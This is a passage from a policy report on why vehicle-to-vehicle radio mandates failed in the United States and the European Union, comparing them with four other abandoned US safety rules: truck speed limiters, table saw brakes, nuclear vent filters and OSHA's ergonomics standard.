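The Transportation Department opposed the plan in writing. It argued that 30 megahertz could not support the full range of safety uses and that C-V2X was new and inadequately tested. It also warned that Wi-Fi signals leaking from the lower part of the band might make the upper part unusable. It estimated that the country had already invested more than $2.7 billion in connected vehicles, including about $804 million in direct federal spending on research and testing. Its officials told GAO that they would have to repeat much of this work. They were in the last of five phases of deploying DSRC in November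 2020 and in the second phase for C-V2X in September 2022.

States also had reason to object, because their transport agencies had done most of the building. By May 2022, agencies in 38 states held DSRC licenses. Utah used the radios to request longer green lights for late buses, which raised the share of buses on schedule from 88 to 94 percent. These projects worked with few equipped vehicles, since a city can install radios in its own buses and traffic signals without waiting for others to adopt them.

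The Department also claimed that connected vehicles would eventually bring benefits of more than $800 billion. That is 46 times the FCC's figure, but the two are not comparable. The FCC estimated three years of gains from moving 45 megahertz, while the Department counted the savings from fewer crashes with the whole system in place. The FCC rejected part of the Department's estimate because it covered the cost of crashes in general, without linking that cost to the change in the band. The relevant number was how many crashes the cars could prevent with 75 megahertz but not with 30.

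On that narrower point the Department's case was weak, partly because of NHTSA's own proposal. The FCC noted that NHTSA had found in 2017 that 10 megahertz might be enough for applications that could prevent a large proportion of crashes. ITS America, the connected-transport industry group, estimated after the order that 30 megahertz would probably rule out Left Turn Assist, one of the two warnings NHTSA used to estimate benefits. That is hard to reconcile with NHTSA's design, in which all the warnings used the same message on a single channel. ITS America had a stronger case for newer uses, such as messages from pedestrians' phones and self-driving cars that agree on who changes lanes first. Those might well need more spectrum, but nobody had deployed them.

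### The court's reading of the 1998 law

ITS America and the association of state highway officials asked the federal appeals court in Washington to cancel the transfer of the 45 megahertz but not the switch to C-V2X. An amateur radio group asked the court to cancel the whole order. The court rejected every argument in August 2022.

The transport groups relied on the 1998 law, which they said limited the FCC's usual freedom to reassign spectrum. Judge Walker (2022), in *Intelligent Transportation Society of America v. Federal Communications Commission*, read the words "consider, in consultation with" as requiring the FCC only to take account of the Department's views and of what vehicles needed, which it had done over at least twenty paragraphs. The radio group went further, claiming that the law gave the Department a veto. Walker replied that under this reading the Department could demand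 any band for transport whenever the FCC was allocating spectrum, and that Congress would not have granted such a power so indirectly.

The ruling still limited the FCC's power to take back the band. If the FCC had reserved the band on the last day of 1999 and arbitrarily taken it back the next day, Walker wrote, it would have broken the general law on agency decisions, which requires good reasons for a change of policy. Twenty years of little use gave the FCC those reasons. License holders also could not claim that the FCC had revoked their licenses, because they could provide essentially the same services in the upper 30 megahertz, even if they needed new equipment.

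In 2020 the carmakers' main association had also promised to deploy five million radios within five years if the FCC kept the whole band for vehicles. The transport groups complained that the FCC had not responded to this offer, but Walker held that it did not have to. The FCC thought even a fully developed system would not need 75 megahertz, so deploying more radios would not have met its objection.

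By then the Transportation Department no longer had the president's support. Under President Biden, the Justice Department had joined the FCC in defending an order that the Transportation Department had fought under President Trump. Walker took this to mean that the executive branch had dropped the Transportation Department's objections. A body outside the Transportation Department's control could therefore block NHTSA's mandate, and the Department had only a right to be heard.

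### The end of DSRC

In March 2024 the FCC, by then with a Democratic majority, turned down carmakers' request to reconsider. That November it completed the change with a second order, *Use of the 5.850-5.925 GHz Band* (2024), which gave DSRC two years from the rules' publication in the Federal Register. DSRC must therefore stop by December 14, 2026, and the FCC does not appear to have extended the deadline.

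The FCC also refused to require compensation. Utah wanted the makers and users of Wi-Fi equipment to pay for replacing its radios, as mobile phone companies had paid to move microwave users in the 1990s. The FCC agreed with the cable industry that there was no practical way to collect money from millions of Wi-Fi users. It also cited a Supreme Court ruling that no license holder has a vested interest in a frequency. Utah lost the money it had spent preparing for the expected mandate, even though the federal government had encouraged the investment and paid for part of it.

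Few license holders remained to object. The FCC counted 124 in *Wireless Telecommunications Bureau and Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Provide Guidance* (2025). Of these, 82 had never certified that they had left the lower part of the band, as they had to do by July 2022. The FCC thought many of them probably had no registered radios there or had left on time without reporting it.

C-V2X now has the remaining band to itself, but the FCC did not specify which version cars must use. According to the FCC's Federal Register summary, *Use of the 5.850–5.925 GHz Band* (2024), T-Mobile argued that writing one version into the rules would freeze the technology. The chipmaker Autotalks warned that three successive versions could not communicate with one another and wanted the FCC to name the ones it would allow. The FCC chose flexibility and said it expected the industry to keep all equipment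 compatible. If it doesn't, the United States could again end up with incompatible car radios, this time even though they all use C-V2X.

Deployment is still at the pilot stage in late 2026. The FCC began letting some operators use C-V2X in early 2023, and USDOT, which had called the technology untested three years before, welcomed the "certainty" this gave the industry. The first American "Day One Deployment District" followed in 2025, according to 5GAA (2026). By late summer 2026, three sites in Arizona, Texas and Utah that share a $60 million federal program still had to prove their systems were ready, according to USDOT's *V2X Accelerator Reaches Critical Milestone*. Texas and Utah held their demonstrations in July and August, and Arizona planned one for later in the year. Some carmakers' own vehicles took part, which is progress, but the demonstrations mostly showed messages between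 cars and the roadside, such as red-light warnings and ambulance priority, rather than the car-to-car warnings NHTSA wanted.

### Which came first, the empty band or the missing mandate?

Transportation Department officials told GAO that the FCC's 2013 proposal to share the band was a significant reason for the limited deployment, because it made firms doubt that the spectrum would stay available. If they are right, the proposal helped cause the low use that led the FCC to take the band back.

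Carmakers support this account. General Motors told GAO that it stopped building Cadillacs with the radios because of the uncertainty over spectrum, and Toyota cited the same worry when it halted its plans in 2019. The promise of five million radios depended on keeping the whole band. Europe offers some support as well. Volkswagen decided in 2019 to equip the Golf without a mandate, and by its own estimate had over two million equipped cars on the road by 2022, which suggests that one large carmaker can decide to go first. But American carmakers were lobbying to keep the band at the time, so they had a strong reason to blame the uncertainty over spectrum.

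The dates fit the Department's account less well. General Motors announced its equipped Cadillac in September 2014, 19 months after the FCC proposed sharing the band and within weeks of NHTSA's advance notice. The threat to the band did not deter the company, and the prospect of a mandate probably encouraged it. NHTSA proposed the rule in January 2017, while the sharing dispute was still unresolved. The Trump administration shelved the rule later that year, three years before the FCC took the 45 megahertz, so the loss of the band cannot have caused that stall, although pressure from companies that wanted the band may have.

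Without a mandate, the network effect was also enough to keep the band nearly empty. Even if all five million promised radios had been installed, only about 2 percent of the fleet would have had them, and about one encounter in 3,000 would have been between two equipped cars. China has tried strong government support instead. A 2020 national strategy aimed to put C-V2X in half of new vehicles by 2025, and 20 cities now have full coverage. But TechInsights' *China C-V2X* (2026) puts the share of vehicles with the radio at about 4 percent in 2025, and its forecast of about 25 percent by 2030 depends on government mandates.

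The evidence therefore fits better with the band sitting empty for lack of a mandate than with the mandate stalling because the band was under threat. The years before 2013 are weak further evidence for this. Nobody was threatening the band then, and carmakers still sold no equipped cars, but they had only had workable access to it since 2008, and the big road test in Ann Arbor did not start until 2012. Later, the threat gave hesitant carmakers another reason to wait. The stalled mandate then collapsed when the FCC banned the radio on which NHTSA had based its draft rule, because a new administration could no longer simply pick up the old draft.

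If uncertainty about spectrum was what held American carmakers back, C-V2X should spread quickly over the next few years. They still have no mandate, but they now have settled rules, a single family of radio technology and a band that nobody is proposing to shrink. An older industry forecast, in Microwave Journal's *The Challenges and Opportunities with Implementing V2X*, was that C-V2X would be in only 16 percent of the vehicles built in North America in 2030 because of the smaller band and the lack of a mandate.

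## Europe's vote against a Wi-Fi standard for connected cars

The European Union tried to regulate connected cars while the American rule was stalled. It chose a standard closely related to DSRC, and some of the same companies lobbied over it. One big difference was that Europe never took back the radio spectrum it had reserved for road safety. In 2008 the European Commission had set aside 30 megahertz of the 5.9 GHz band in every member country, as much as the FCC would leave American cars in 2020. National governments still voted the European rule down in July 2019, four months after the Commission adopted it.

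### What the regulation would have required

European carmakers first tried to manage without a law. In 2011 the members of the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an industry group, announced that they would start large-scale deployment by 2015. They missed that date, and the European Commission concluded that they needed a common approach first. After several years of expert meetings, it adopted *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 13.3.2019 supplementing Directive 2010/40/EU* (2019).

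The regulation applied to "stations", meaning the radio units in cars, beside roads and in handheld devices, as well as the servers in traffic control centers. It specified how stations had to format messages, communicate by radio at short range and prove their identity. From 31 December 2019, nobody could have sold or started using a station that did not comply. But carmakers could leave the radio out, and countries did not have to build anything along their roads. NHTSA had considered a similar "if-equipped" standard and rejected it because too few cars would have had the radio.

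The Commission's impact assessment favored setting specifications first and requiring the radio in all new vehicles later, but only after a separate analysis. It estimated that the specifications alone would bring benefits of €78.9 billion and costs of €19.1 billion between 2020 and 2035. Adding a mandate would raise these to €128.9 billion and €32.3 billion, increasing the net benefit from about €60 billion to €97 billion. The first estimate depended on many carmakers choosing to install the radio once a standard existed. The Commission's internal review board had reservations, partly because the assessment did not make clear why two steps were better than one.

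The Commission also decided who would run the security system, a question NHTSA had left open. It would run the system itself until a permanent body existed, and it had assigned €4 million to the first phase. This arrangement later drew one of the legal objections to the regulation.

### Why opponents called it a Wi-Fi mandate

Any station that used the 5.9 GHz band had to follow a technical profile written for ITS-G5, the European radio built on the same Wi-Fi standard as DSRC. The Commission chose ITS-G5 because it was mature, tested and already in use, and because all cars had to be able to communicate with one another. It named C-V2X as a candidate to add later. A firm that wanted to add a new radio would submit its specifications, an expert group would give an opinion within six months, and the Commission could then amend the regulation. Any amendment had to keep new radios compatible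 with those already on the road "or specify a suitable migration path."

C-V2X could not meet the compatibility condition because it cannot exchange messages with Wi-Fi radios, as the Commission acknowledged. Four trade associations from the mobile and connected-car industries criticized the condition in an open letter, GSMA's *Europe should avoid a false start on C-ITS* (2019). They argued that it would block any newer technology and "de facto mandate" Wi-Fi.

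The signatories did not mention the migration path, which would have let the Commission bring in C-V2X with a plan for older cars. They still had a point, because the Commission would have decided whether to use that path, and each year of Wi-Fi car sales would have made migration more expensive. Until then, a carmaker that preferred C-V2X would probably have had to choose between installing both radios and installing neither.

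The associations wanted the Commission to support both radios. But the two were incompatible, so dividing cars evenly between them would halve the number of encounters in which cars could warn each other. A technology-neutral rule sets a result and lets firms choose how to reach it. The result that mattered here was that any two cars could communicate, and no rule can guarantee that while letting each firm pick either radio. The dispute was therefore about whether a common network soon was worth more than the freedom to switch to a radio that might turn out better.

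Later events supported each side on a different point. The associations cited plans by 14 Chinese carmakers to launch C-V2X as early as 2021 and a commitment to put it in all new models in the United States from 2022. Deployment in both countries has been far slower, so C-V2X was much less ready for the mass market than its supporters suggested. But the associations also warned that Europe might isolate its car industry by committing to Wi-Fi, and 16 months later the FCC decided to ban Wi-Fi-based car radios in the United States.

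### The coalitions

Volkswagen, Renault, Toyota and the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium backed the Wi-Fi standard. BMW, Daimler, Ford and PSA (the maker of Peugeot and Citroën) wanted C-V2X, as did Deutsche Telekom, Ericsson, Huawei, Qualcomm and most of the mobile phone industry. News reports often described the fight as Wi-Fi against 5G, although the version of C-V2X ready in 2019 was based on 4G.

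Carmakers disagreed within both Germany, where Volkswagen was at odds with BMW and Daimler, and France, where Renault was at odds with PSA. In April 2019 the heads of BMW and Deutsche Telekom wrote to the German transport minister, asking him to oppose the regulation, according to IT Pro's *EU Commission's connected car plans rejected by member states*. Germany and France both voted against it, against the wishes of Volkswagen and Renault, as Autovista24's *European nations oust WiFi connected car plans in favour of 5G* (2019) pointed out.

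### From clearance in April to rejection in July

Opponents first tried to block the regulation in the European Parliament. On 8 April its transport committee voted 16 to 11, with four abstentions, to object to it, according to *MEPs adopt objection to delegated act* by the Brussels news service Agence Europe. Nine days later the full Parliament declined to adopt the objection, which the French liberal Dominique Riquet had introduced. Only the Council, where national governments vote, could still block the regulation.

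A delegated act passes unless somebody objects, so the Commission did not need a majority in the Council. To block the act, opponents needed 21 of the EU's 28 member countries, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council postpones its decision on deployment of cooperative intelligent transport systems* (2019). The Council usually needs only 55 percent of the countries, but the EU treaties raise this to 72 percent when it acts without a proposal from the Commission.

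The Council of the European Union's *Decision to raise objections to the delegated act* (2019) traces how governments came to oppose the regulation. Only four sent in written concerns at first. In May the Council gave itself two more months, until 13 July, so that its Legal Service could write an opinion. On 26 June seven governments said they would object and four supported the regulation, while many others were still undecided. When the governments' ambassadors in Brussels met again eight days later, 21 countries were against it. The Council formally objected on 8 July, five days before the deadline.

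Twenty-one governments supported the objection, exactly the number required. If one of them had abstained, the regulation would have become law. The outcome may have been less close than it looks, because some of the other seven governments might have joined the objection if their votes had been needed.

### The legal doubts

Some governments disliked how the Commission had made the rule as much as the radio it had chosen. The Council of the European Union's *Joint comments by Bulgaria, Denmark and Spain* (2019) lists their complaints. The Commission published its impact assessment on the same day as the regulation, although the underlying law required the assessment to come first. It refused to show one government's expert the draft assessment. The three governments also wrote that, at the last expert meeting, the Commission did not hand out the full text and forbade experts to photograph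 the parts it showed on a screen.

They also questioned whether the Commission had exceeded its powers. They suggested that choosing one technology over another might be a political decision that belonged to the legislature. They objected to the Commission appointing itself to run the security system, and to a clause that let it issue interim measures whenever it judged there was an emergency.

The Council's Legal Service delivered its opinion on 14 June. It had doubts about the scope of the Commission's provisions and about technological neutrality, according to Agence Europe's *Council of EU's Legal Service has doubts about deployment*. The Council's staff later released most of the opinion but kept some paragraphs secret because the advice in them applied to delegated acts in general (Council of the European Union, *Public access to documents*, 2021).

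A government with no opinion about car radios therefore had a reason to object, because the regulation could set a precedent for other fields. Bulgaria and Denmark, two of the three countries that asked for the legal opinion, have no large carmaker to protect. The opinion may well have brought in the last votes, but the industry letter appeared in the same weeks, so it is unclear from the dates which of the two persuaded the undecided governments.

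### What Europe built without the rule

Volkswagen went ahead with the Wi-Fi radio and made the system, which it calls Car2X, standard on the eighth-generation Golf. The crash-testing organization Euro NCAP gave the system a safety award. By late 2025 the group had built 2.3 million vehicles with it, according to *45.000 fewer crashes. It starts with a signal* (2025), by Volkswagen's software company CARIAD. That figure casts doubt on the carmaker's earlier estimate that over two million equipped cars were already on the road in 2022. When the EU revised its transport-systems law in late 2023, the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium counted only 1.5 million.

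The commitment has since weakened. Volkswagen's *A milestone for greater road safety* lists Car2X as an option on eight models, including the Golf, and as standard only on the ID.7. Drivers also have to switch Car2X on.

The EU has roughly 250 million cars, so fewer than 1 percent have the radio. If the equipped cars were spread evenly and every driver had switched the radio on, about one encounter in 12,000 would be between two of them. CARIAD's promise of 45,000 fewer crashes is also too high. That is the total number of rear-end crashes with injuries in Germany in 2024, and the study CARIAD cites found in simulation that automatic partial braking could prevent 80 percent of such crashes, while the system on sale mainly warns the driver.

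Cars with the radio can also receive warnings from roadside equipment. Germany's motorway company has put the radio on more than 1,000 roadworks trailers, and Austria has covered its whole motorway network. One trailer can warn every equipped car that passes, so the benefit of roadside warnings grows in proportion to the share of cars with the radio. The benefit of cars warning each other grows with the square of that share. This difference probably helps explain why public road operators kept investing after the regulation failed.

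Lawmakers meanwhile put into law the parts of the regulation that did not depend on the choice of radio. In November 2023 the EU amended its 2010 transport-systems directive, the law under which the Commission had acted. The amended directive covers the security of connected-car messages and interim measures in emergencies, so the legislature has now openly addressed matters that governments had accused the Commission of deciding for itself. The directive's common system of trust applies whatever radio a car uses. Member countries had until 21 December 2025 to write the changes into national law.

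The Commission still has not replaced the technical specifications. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 12 November 2024 establishing a working programme* (2024) schedules new ones for 2024 to 2027 "where necessary." The timetable does not bind the Commission, and the plan does not require radios in cars. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records a first workshop in June 2025 and a supporting study due to start in 2026. It also wrongly states that Parliament objected in 2019. The Commission originally promised specifications by 2018, so they are at least eight years late.

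In September 2025 road operators and carmakers published their own common profile, beginning with the Wi-Fi radio. EU lawmakers writing any new rule will have to decide what happens to the cars that already have that radio. The 2019 vote kept the compatibility condition out of the law, but the Volkswagen cars already in use have created much the same problem.

### How far the comparison with America goes

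| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Text published | January 2017 | March 2019 |
| Radio compulsory in new cars | Yes, in all by 2023 | No, a mandate might have followed |
| Short-range radio | DSRC | ITS-G5, built on the same Wi-Fi standard |
| Reserved band | 75 megahertz from 1999, cut to 30 in 2020 | 30 megahertz from 2008, never cut |
| What stopped the rule | A new administration shelved it, then the FCC banned the radio | 21 governments objected |
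| Cars built with the radio | About 25,000 Cadillacs | About 2.3 million Volkswagen group vehicles |

The European case shows that a rule for connected cars can fail even if cars keep their radio band. Losing the band still mattered in the United States, because it made NHTSA's old draft rule unusable.

The dispute over which radio to use mattered at different stages in Europe and the United States. In Europe it was central to the fight from the start. In the United States, C-V2X had only just emerged when the Trump administration shelved the rule in 2017, so the dispute explains the rule's final withdrawal in 2023 better than the original stall.

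It is also impossible to tell from two failures which of their shared features caused them. Both rules involved a device that is nearly useless to its first buyers, a security system that nobody had yet built and carmakers that disagreed with one another. In 2015 the EU did make a different car radio, eCall, compulsory in new types of car and van. It phones the emergency services after a crash and works even if no other car has it. Its adoption fits the idea that the network effect makes V2V rules so hard to pass, but eCall also used existing phone networks and did not face the same choice between incompatible radios.

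The American stall may have helped cause the European failure. Ford, Toyota and 5GAA were active on both continents, and the associations that lobbied the Council cited Toyota's halted American plans as a reason for Europe not to commit to Wi-Fi.

The European vote was also close. If one more government had declined to vote against the Commission's regulation, it would have become law despite a bitter dispute over technology.

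## Four other safety rules that were dropped

The network effect and the dispute over radios cannot fully explain why safety mandates fail, because American regulators have also dropped rules that involved neither. A speed limiter works on one truck whatever other trucks carry, and a table saw brake protects its owner from the first day. Regulators worked for years on rules requiring these two devices, on a rule requiring filters for nuclear reactors, and on a standard to reduce workplace injuries, but none of the four lasted until firms had to comply.

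### Speed limiters for heavy trucks

Modern heavy trucks have an engine computer that can cap their speed. In September 2016 NHTSA and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, proposed requiring the cap on vehicles weighing more than 26,000 pounds. The agencies were responding to petitions for such a rule, filed by the American Trucking Associations, the main trade group for trucking companies, and by Schneider National and nine other carriers.

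A truck carries about a quarter less energy into a crash at 65 miles an hour than at 75, because that energy grows with the square of speed. The agencies estimated that a 65-mile-an-hour cap would save 63 to 214 lives a year, worth $716 million to $2.4 billion, according to FMCSA and NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Federal Motor Carrier Safety Regulations* (2025). They expected another $848 million in fuel and emissions savings. They estimated the yearly cost at $209 million to $1.561 billion, depending on the speed chosen for the cap. Even the lowest estimated benefits at 65 miles an hour, about $1.56 billion with the fuel savings, roughly equaled the highest cost for any speed.

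The agencies never chose a speed for the cap. They asked the public to choose among 60, 65 and 68 miles an hour, and the few who answered split almost evenly. Trucking companies knew a cap might be coming but could not work out what it would cost them.

Independent drivers had the most to lose because many drivers earn by the mile. Federal rules allow 11 hours of driving in a shift. A driver paid by the mile who held a steady 65 miles an hour instead of 70 would cover 715 miles in that time instead of 770 and earn 7 percent less. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association led the opposition. Fleets that already capped their trucks' speed would have lost little, and their faster competitors would have had to slow down, which probably helps explain the petitions. Other motorists would have received most of the safety benefit.

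Opponents also argued that the rule could cause crashes, because cars traveling at 75 mph would more often come up behind trucks traveling at 65 mph and overtake them. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which supported the rule, replied that such differences in speed already exist. The agencies could not settle the argument because they had estimated how much less severe crashes would be, but not whether there would be more or fewer of them.

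The first Trump administration left the proposal pending. In May 2022, under President Biden, FMCSA announced that it would write a revised version, and it received 15,638 comments. More than 15,000 opposed the plan and about 300 supported it. That split reflects how well drivers had organized more than the merits of the plan, and the supporters included the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal body that investigates crashes. FMCSA never published the revised proposal, and on July 24, 2025 the two agencies behind the project withdrew it entirely.

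The agencies gave eight reasons for dropping the rule, of which the missing estimate of crash numbers was the most serious. They also noted that the proposed top speeds of 60 to 68 miles an hour were below the legal limit on many roads, including rural interstates in more than half the states, and that Congress had repealed the national speed limit in 1995. A weaker reason was that automatic emergency braking might prevent many of the same crashes, since their rule requiring it on heavy trucks was itself only a proposal at the time. They also cited gaps in the data, which they had had almost nine years to fill.

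Operators can still use speed limiters despite the withdrawal. By 2016, Coach USA had capped its buses at 68 miles an hour for about ten years, and other operators also cap their speeds, partly to save fuel. The rule would mainly have affected owners who do not want a cap, probably including those with the fastest trucks.

### Finger-saving brakes for table saws

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat surface, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In 1999 Stephen Gass, a physicist and patent attorney, invented a brake that stops the blade when it touches skin. The saw sends a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity much better than dry wood, so a finger touching the blade changes the signal, and the saw drives a block of aluminum into the teeth. The blade stops within milliseconds and drops below the table, and the user usually gets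 only a nick. The owner then has to replace the brake cartridge and usually the blade.

Established manufacturers would not license the invention, so Gass founded SawStop to make the saws. In April 2003, Gass and two colleagues petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of protection on every table saw. The agency voted to grant the petition in July 2006, according to CPSC's *Revised Final Table Saws Market Research Report*. It asked the public for information in October 2011, proposed a rule in May 2017 and proposed a revised version in November 2023.

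The rule would have required a saw to cut no more than 3.5 millimeters into an artificial finger moving toward the blade at one meter per second. Cuts deeper than about 4 millimeters tend to need complicated treatment, and the agency set the limit slightly lower because the artificial finger has no outer layer of skin. Manufacturers would have had three years to comply. Woodworking Network's *CPSC drops plan to require table saw safety devices* reported that people in the trade had expected the rule to take effect soon.

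#### Injuries and costs

CPSC estimated in *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023) that doctors and hospitals treat about 49,000 blade injuries a year. About 9 percent are amputations, but these account for 55 percent of the $3.97 billion total cost. More than two thirds of that total is the value the agency placed on pain and suffering, which it based on jury awards.

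An expensive brake on a cheap saw could be worth its price. Each year about one bench saw (the small, portable kind) in 180 injures somebody, at an average cost of about $73,000. Injuries therefore cost about $411 a year per saw, or $3,503 over a ten-year life after discounting. The agency put the total cost of the rule at $338 to $1,210 per bench saw.

The agency estimated that the rule's benefits would exceed its costs by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. Richard Trumka Jr., one of the commissioners, thought this might be the greatest net benefit of any rule in the agency's history. The agency wrote that it assumed the brakes would prevent 90 percent of the cost of injuries, but its final table mistakenly uses the full cost. Applying the 90 percent assumption lowers the range to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion.

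The agency expected the brakes to more than double the price of the cheapest bench saws, to $400 or more, and to reduce total sales by 17 to 50 percent. Some people who could not afford a new saw would have kept an old one or used a hand-held circular saw, which might be more dangerous. *Facts About CPSC's Proposed Table Saw Rule*, published by the manufacturers' trade group, the Power Tool Institute, cites a review that concluded the rule would make the country $388 million a year worse off.

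Much of this disagreement was about an older device, the plastic guard that covers the blade. Since 2010 a voluntary industry standard has required an improved, modular guard, and the law bars the agency from issuing a rule if a voluntary standard already deals adequately with the hazard. The agency's study of injuries in 2017 found the risk about seven times higher on saws without the new guard. If the guard caused that whole difference, and half of all saws had it, injuries should have fallen by about 43 percent. But they stayed at around 30,000 emergency room visits a year from 2010 to 2021, although most saws had the new guard by the end. The manufacturers' group found a 9 percent fall by starting from 2002, which is still far less than 43 percent. Possible reasons for the gap are that many users take the guard off and that careful people may be more likely to buy saws that have one.

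The manufacturers also argued that a brake makes people careless. They calculated from SawStop's data that its customers touch the blade nearly five times as often as other users. That may be true, but SawStop told the agency that the brake had activated more than 7,000 times without a severe injury.

#### One company's patents

The rule did not require a particular technology, but SawStop held more than 100 patents, and nobody knew whether a rival could meet the standard without infringing them. Bosch had sold a saw that pulled the blade out of the way without destroying it, but a federal trade agency barred imports of the saw in January 2017 for infringing two SawStop patents. The CPSC had no power to make SawStop license its technology. It also left royalties out of its cost estimates because they move money from one party to another. That is standard practice for measuring the cost to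 society, but saw buyers would still have paid the royalties.

Peter Feldman, the only commissioner to vote against the revised proposal, objected that the agency risked creating a monopoly. Trumka replied that other saw makers might already own suitable technology and be holding it back for fear of lawsuits over their older saws. Both statements are attached to CPSC's *Minutes of Commission Meeting* (2023). Seven of the 23 suppliers were small, and the SBA Office of Advocacy (2024), which represents small firms within the federal government, warned that most or all small manufacturers would leave the market.

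In February 2024, SawStop promised to dedicate one important patent, which runs until 2033, to the public on the day a safety rule took effect, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *SawStop to Dedicate Patent to Public Amid Proposed Safety Rule* (2024). Three months later, SawStop sued Felder, an equipment maker whose safety system CPSC staff had cited as a possible alternative, over three other patents. Commissioners Feldman and Dziak (2024) cited the lawsuit in arguing against the rule, and wrote in *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* that SawStop was "very much a gatekeeper."

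The monopoly objection was a good reason to change the rule but a weaker reason to abandon it, because patents expire and a later compliance date would have met much of the concern. In April 2024, two House members introduced a bill to delay any rule until five years after SawStop's patents expired or became open to other manufacturers. The agency had considered a date more than three years away but did not want to postpone the benefits, and Trumka wanted manufacturers to comply in as little as 30 days.

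After the 2024 election, President Trump removed the three commissioners who had voted for the proposal, and Feldman became acting chairman. In August 2025 the agency announced that it was dropping the rule, which it grouped with others that would "hand unfair market advantages to foreign competitors" (SawStop has had a German owner since 2017). CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) did not mention the injury estimates. The agency formally withdrew the rule in a Federal Register notice (2025) on September 29, more than 22 years after the petition. Any future rule would need a new proposal.

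Bosch eventually reached an agreement with SawStop but never resumed sales of its saw, according to ENR's *Safety Commission Drops Planned Consumer Table Saw Rule*. Large building contractors widely require saws with a brake, while small contractors and hobbyists mostly use saws without one. SawStop's cheapest model costs about $900, and basic saws start at about $130. Felder and Altendorf sell systems that detect a hand before it reaches the blade, but only on large, expensive machines.

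### Filtered vents for nuclear reactors

When the fuel in a nuclear reactor melts, steam and hydrogen build up inside the containment, the sealed structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping. Operators can open a vent to stop the containment from breaking, but the gas they release is radioactive. In General Electric's Mark I and Mark II designs, the gas can pass through a pool of water that traps some of the radioactive material. An external filter would trap much of the rest.

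In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut the power to several Mark I reactors at Fukushima in Japan. Operators had trouble opening the vents, and hydrogen explosions followed. A year later the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owners of 31 American reactors with these designs to install more reliable vents. In November 2012 its staff recommended that it also require filters.

The NRC staff considered four options: keep the existing order, require vents that would still work after the fuel melted, require filters as well, or set a performance standard and let each plant find a way to meet it. The industry and the NRC's own advisory committee preferred the performance standard. The staff thought it would work but take too long, according to *NRC Staff Recommends Filters for BWR Mark I and II Vents* (Kearney, 2012).

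#### Why the numbers did not favor filters

Power Magazine reported that the NRC estimated a filter would cost up to $15 million, while other estimates were $30 million or more. Filters for all 31 reactors would have been a one-time cost of roughly $500 million to $900 million. The plants' owners would have paid for filters that benefited the people living nearby.

Severe accidents are rare, which made the filters hard to justify on cost. If a reactor has a 1 in 50,000 chance of such an accident each year and 25 years left to run, its chance of one over that time is about 1 in 2,000. A $15 million filter would then pay for itself only if it prevented at least $30 billion of damage in an accident. The NRC staff found that the benefits it could express in money did not cover the cost. It still called the filters a "cost-justified substantial safety enhancement" because it gave weight to factors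 it could not price, such as having another layer of protection in case estimates of accident risk were wrong.

This reasoning had to pass a strict legal test. Unless a change is needed for adequate protection of the public, the NRC can impose it on existing reactors only if it substantially increases safety and its benefits justify its cost. A commissioner who doubted the unpriced factors therefore had good grounds to vote against the filters. But Fukushima had just given people reason to distrust calculations that put the odds of such accidents very low.

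#### The decisions of 2013 and 2015

In March 2013 the Commission ordered vents that would work after a meltdown, but it declined to order filters and told its staff to consider them through the slower process of writing a rule. The campaign group Beyond Nuclear reported the vote as 4 to 1, with only the chairwoman, Allison Macfarlane, in favor of ordering filters, while Common Dreams (2013) reported it as 3 to 2. The difference seems to come from how each counted William Ostendorff, who favored filters but wanted to require them through a rule.

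The case for filters weakened during the slower process. In December 2014 the staff, which had wanted an order two years earlier, called the rule "not necessary," according to Three Mile Island Alert, another campaign group. By then the stronger vents were on their way, and the industry planned to pump water into a damaged containment to cool the melted fuel and help keep radioactive material in the pool. With both in place, a filter would add less safety than it would have in 2012.

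On August 19, 2015, the NRC voted 3 to 1, with Jeff Baran dissenting, to stop its staff's work on the filter rule before publishing a draft for comment. Senator Edward Markey complained about this in a statement (Markey's office, 2015). By the usual tests, the filter rule was the least firmly expected of the four, because the evidence for it was a staff recommendation and an instruction to study a rule, with no proposed text. The plants installed the vents the NRC had ordered but did not have to add filters.

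Regulators elsewhere decided differently. Most European reactors had long had filters. Japan's new regulator made them a condition for restarting reactors of this kind, and the French supplier Areva announced the delivery of its fourteenth system two days before the American vote, according to Enformable's *A Fukushima Lesson Unlearned* (2015).

### The ergonomics standard

Ergonomics means fitting a job to the worker's body. Heavy lifting and repeated movements can damage backs, wrists and shoulders. In 1990 Elizabeth Dole, the Republican labor secretary, promised a federal standard to prevent such injuries. The Labor Department's Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took ten years to issue it. For part of the 1990s, Congress barred the agency from spending money on the standard.

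OSHA published the final rule on November 14, 2000, a week after a presidential election whose result was still in dispute. Employers would have had to tell workers about these injuries and, once a worker reported one that met certain conditions, look for the cause and fix the job. They would also have had to keep paying injured workers at least 90 percent of their earnings for up to 90 days. OSHA expected the rule to cover 102 million workers, prevent about 460,000 injuries a year, and produce $9.1 billion in benefits a year at a yearly cost of $4.5 billion. Business groups estimated the cost to be many times higher, in some cases near $100 billion.

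This was the most firmly expected of the four rules because it was already final. It took effect on January 16, 2001, four days before President Bush took office, but it was cancelled before employers' first duties came due in October. The Senate voted 56 to 44 on March 6 to cancel it under the Congressional Review Act, with six Democrats joining all 50 Republicans. The House agreed the next day by 223 to 206, and Bush signed the resolution on March 20. The rule was the first that Congress cancelled under the Act, and the only one until 2017.

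Opponents argued that the rule was vague, that it interfered with state systems for compensating injured workers, and that these injuries were already declining. Supporters could point to a National Academies report from January 2001, which found that physical work contributes to such injuries. Congress could repeal the rule without weighing that evidence in writing, which an agency would have had to do.

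In 2002 the Labor Department switched to voluntary guidelines for particular industries, starting with nursing homes, and occasionally enforced employers' general duty to prevent serious hazards. OSHA has not issued another ergonomics standard, and the Act's ban on reissuing a cancelled rule limits what a new one could require.

### What was missing in each case

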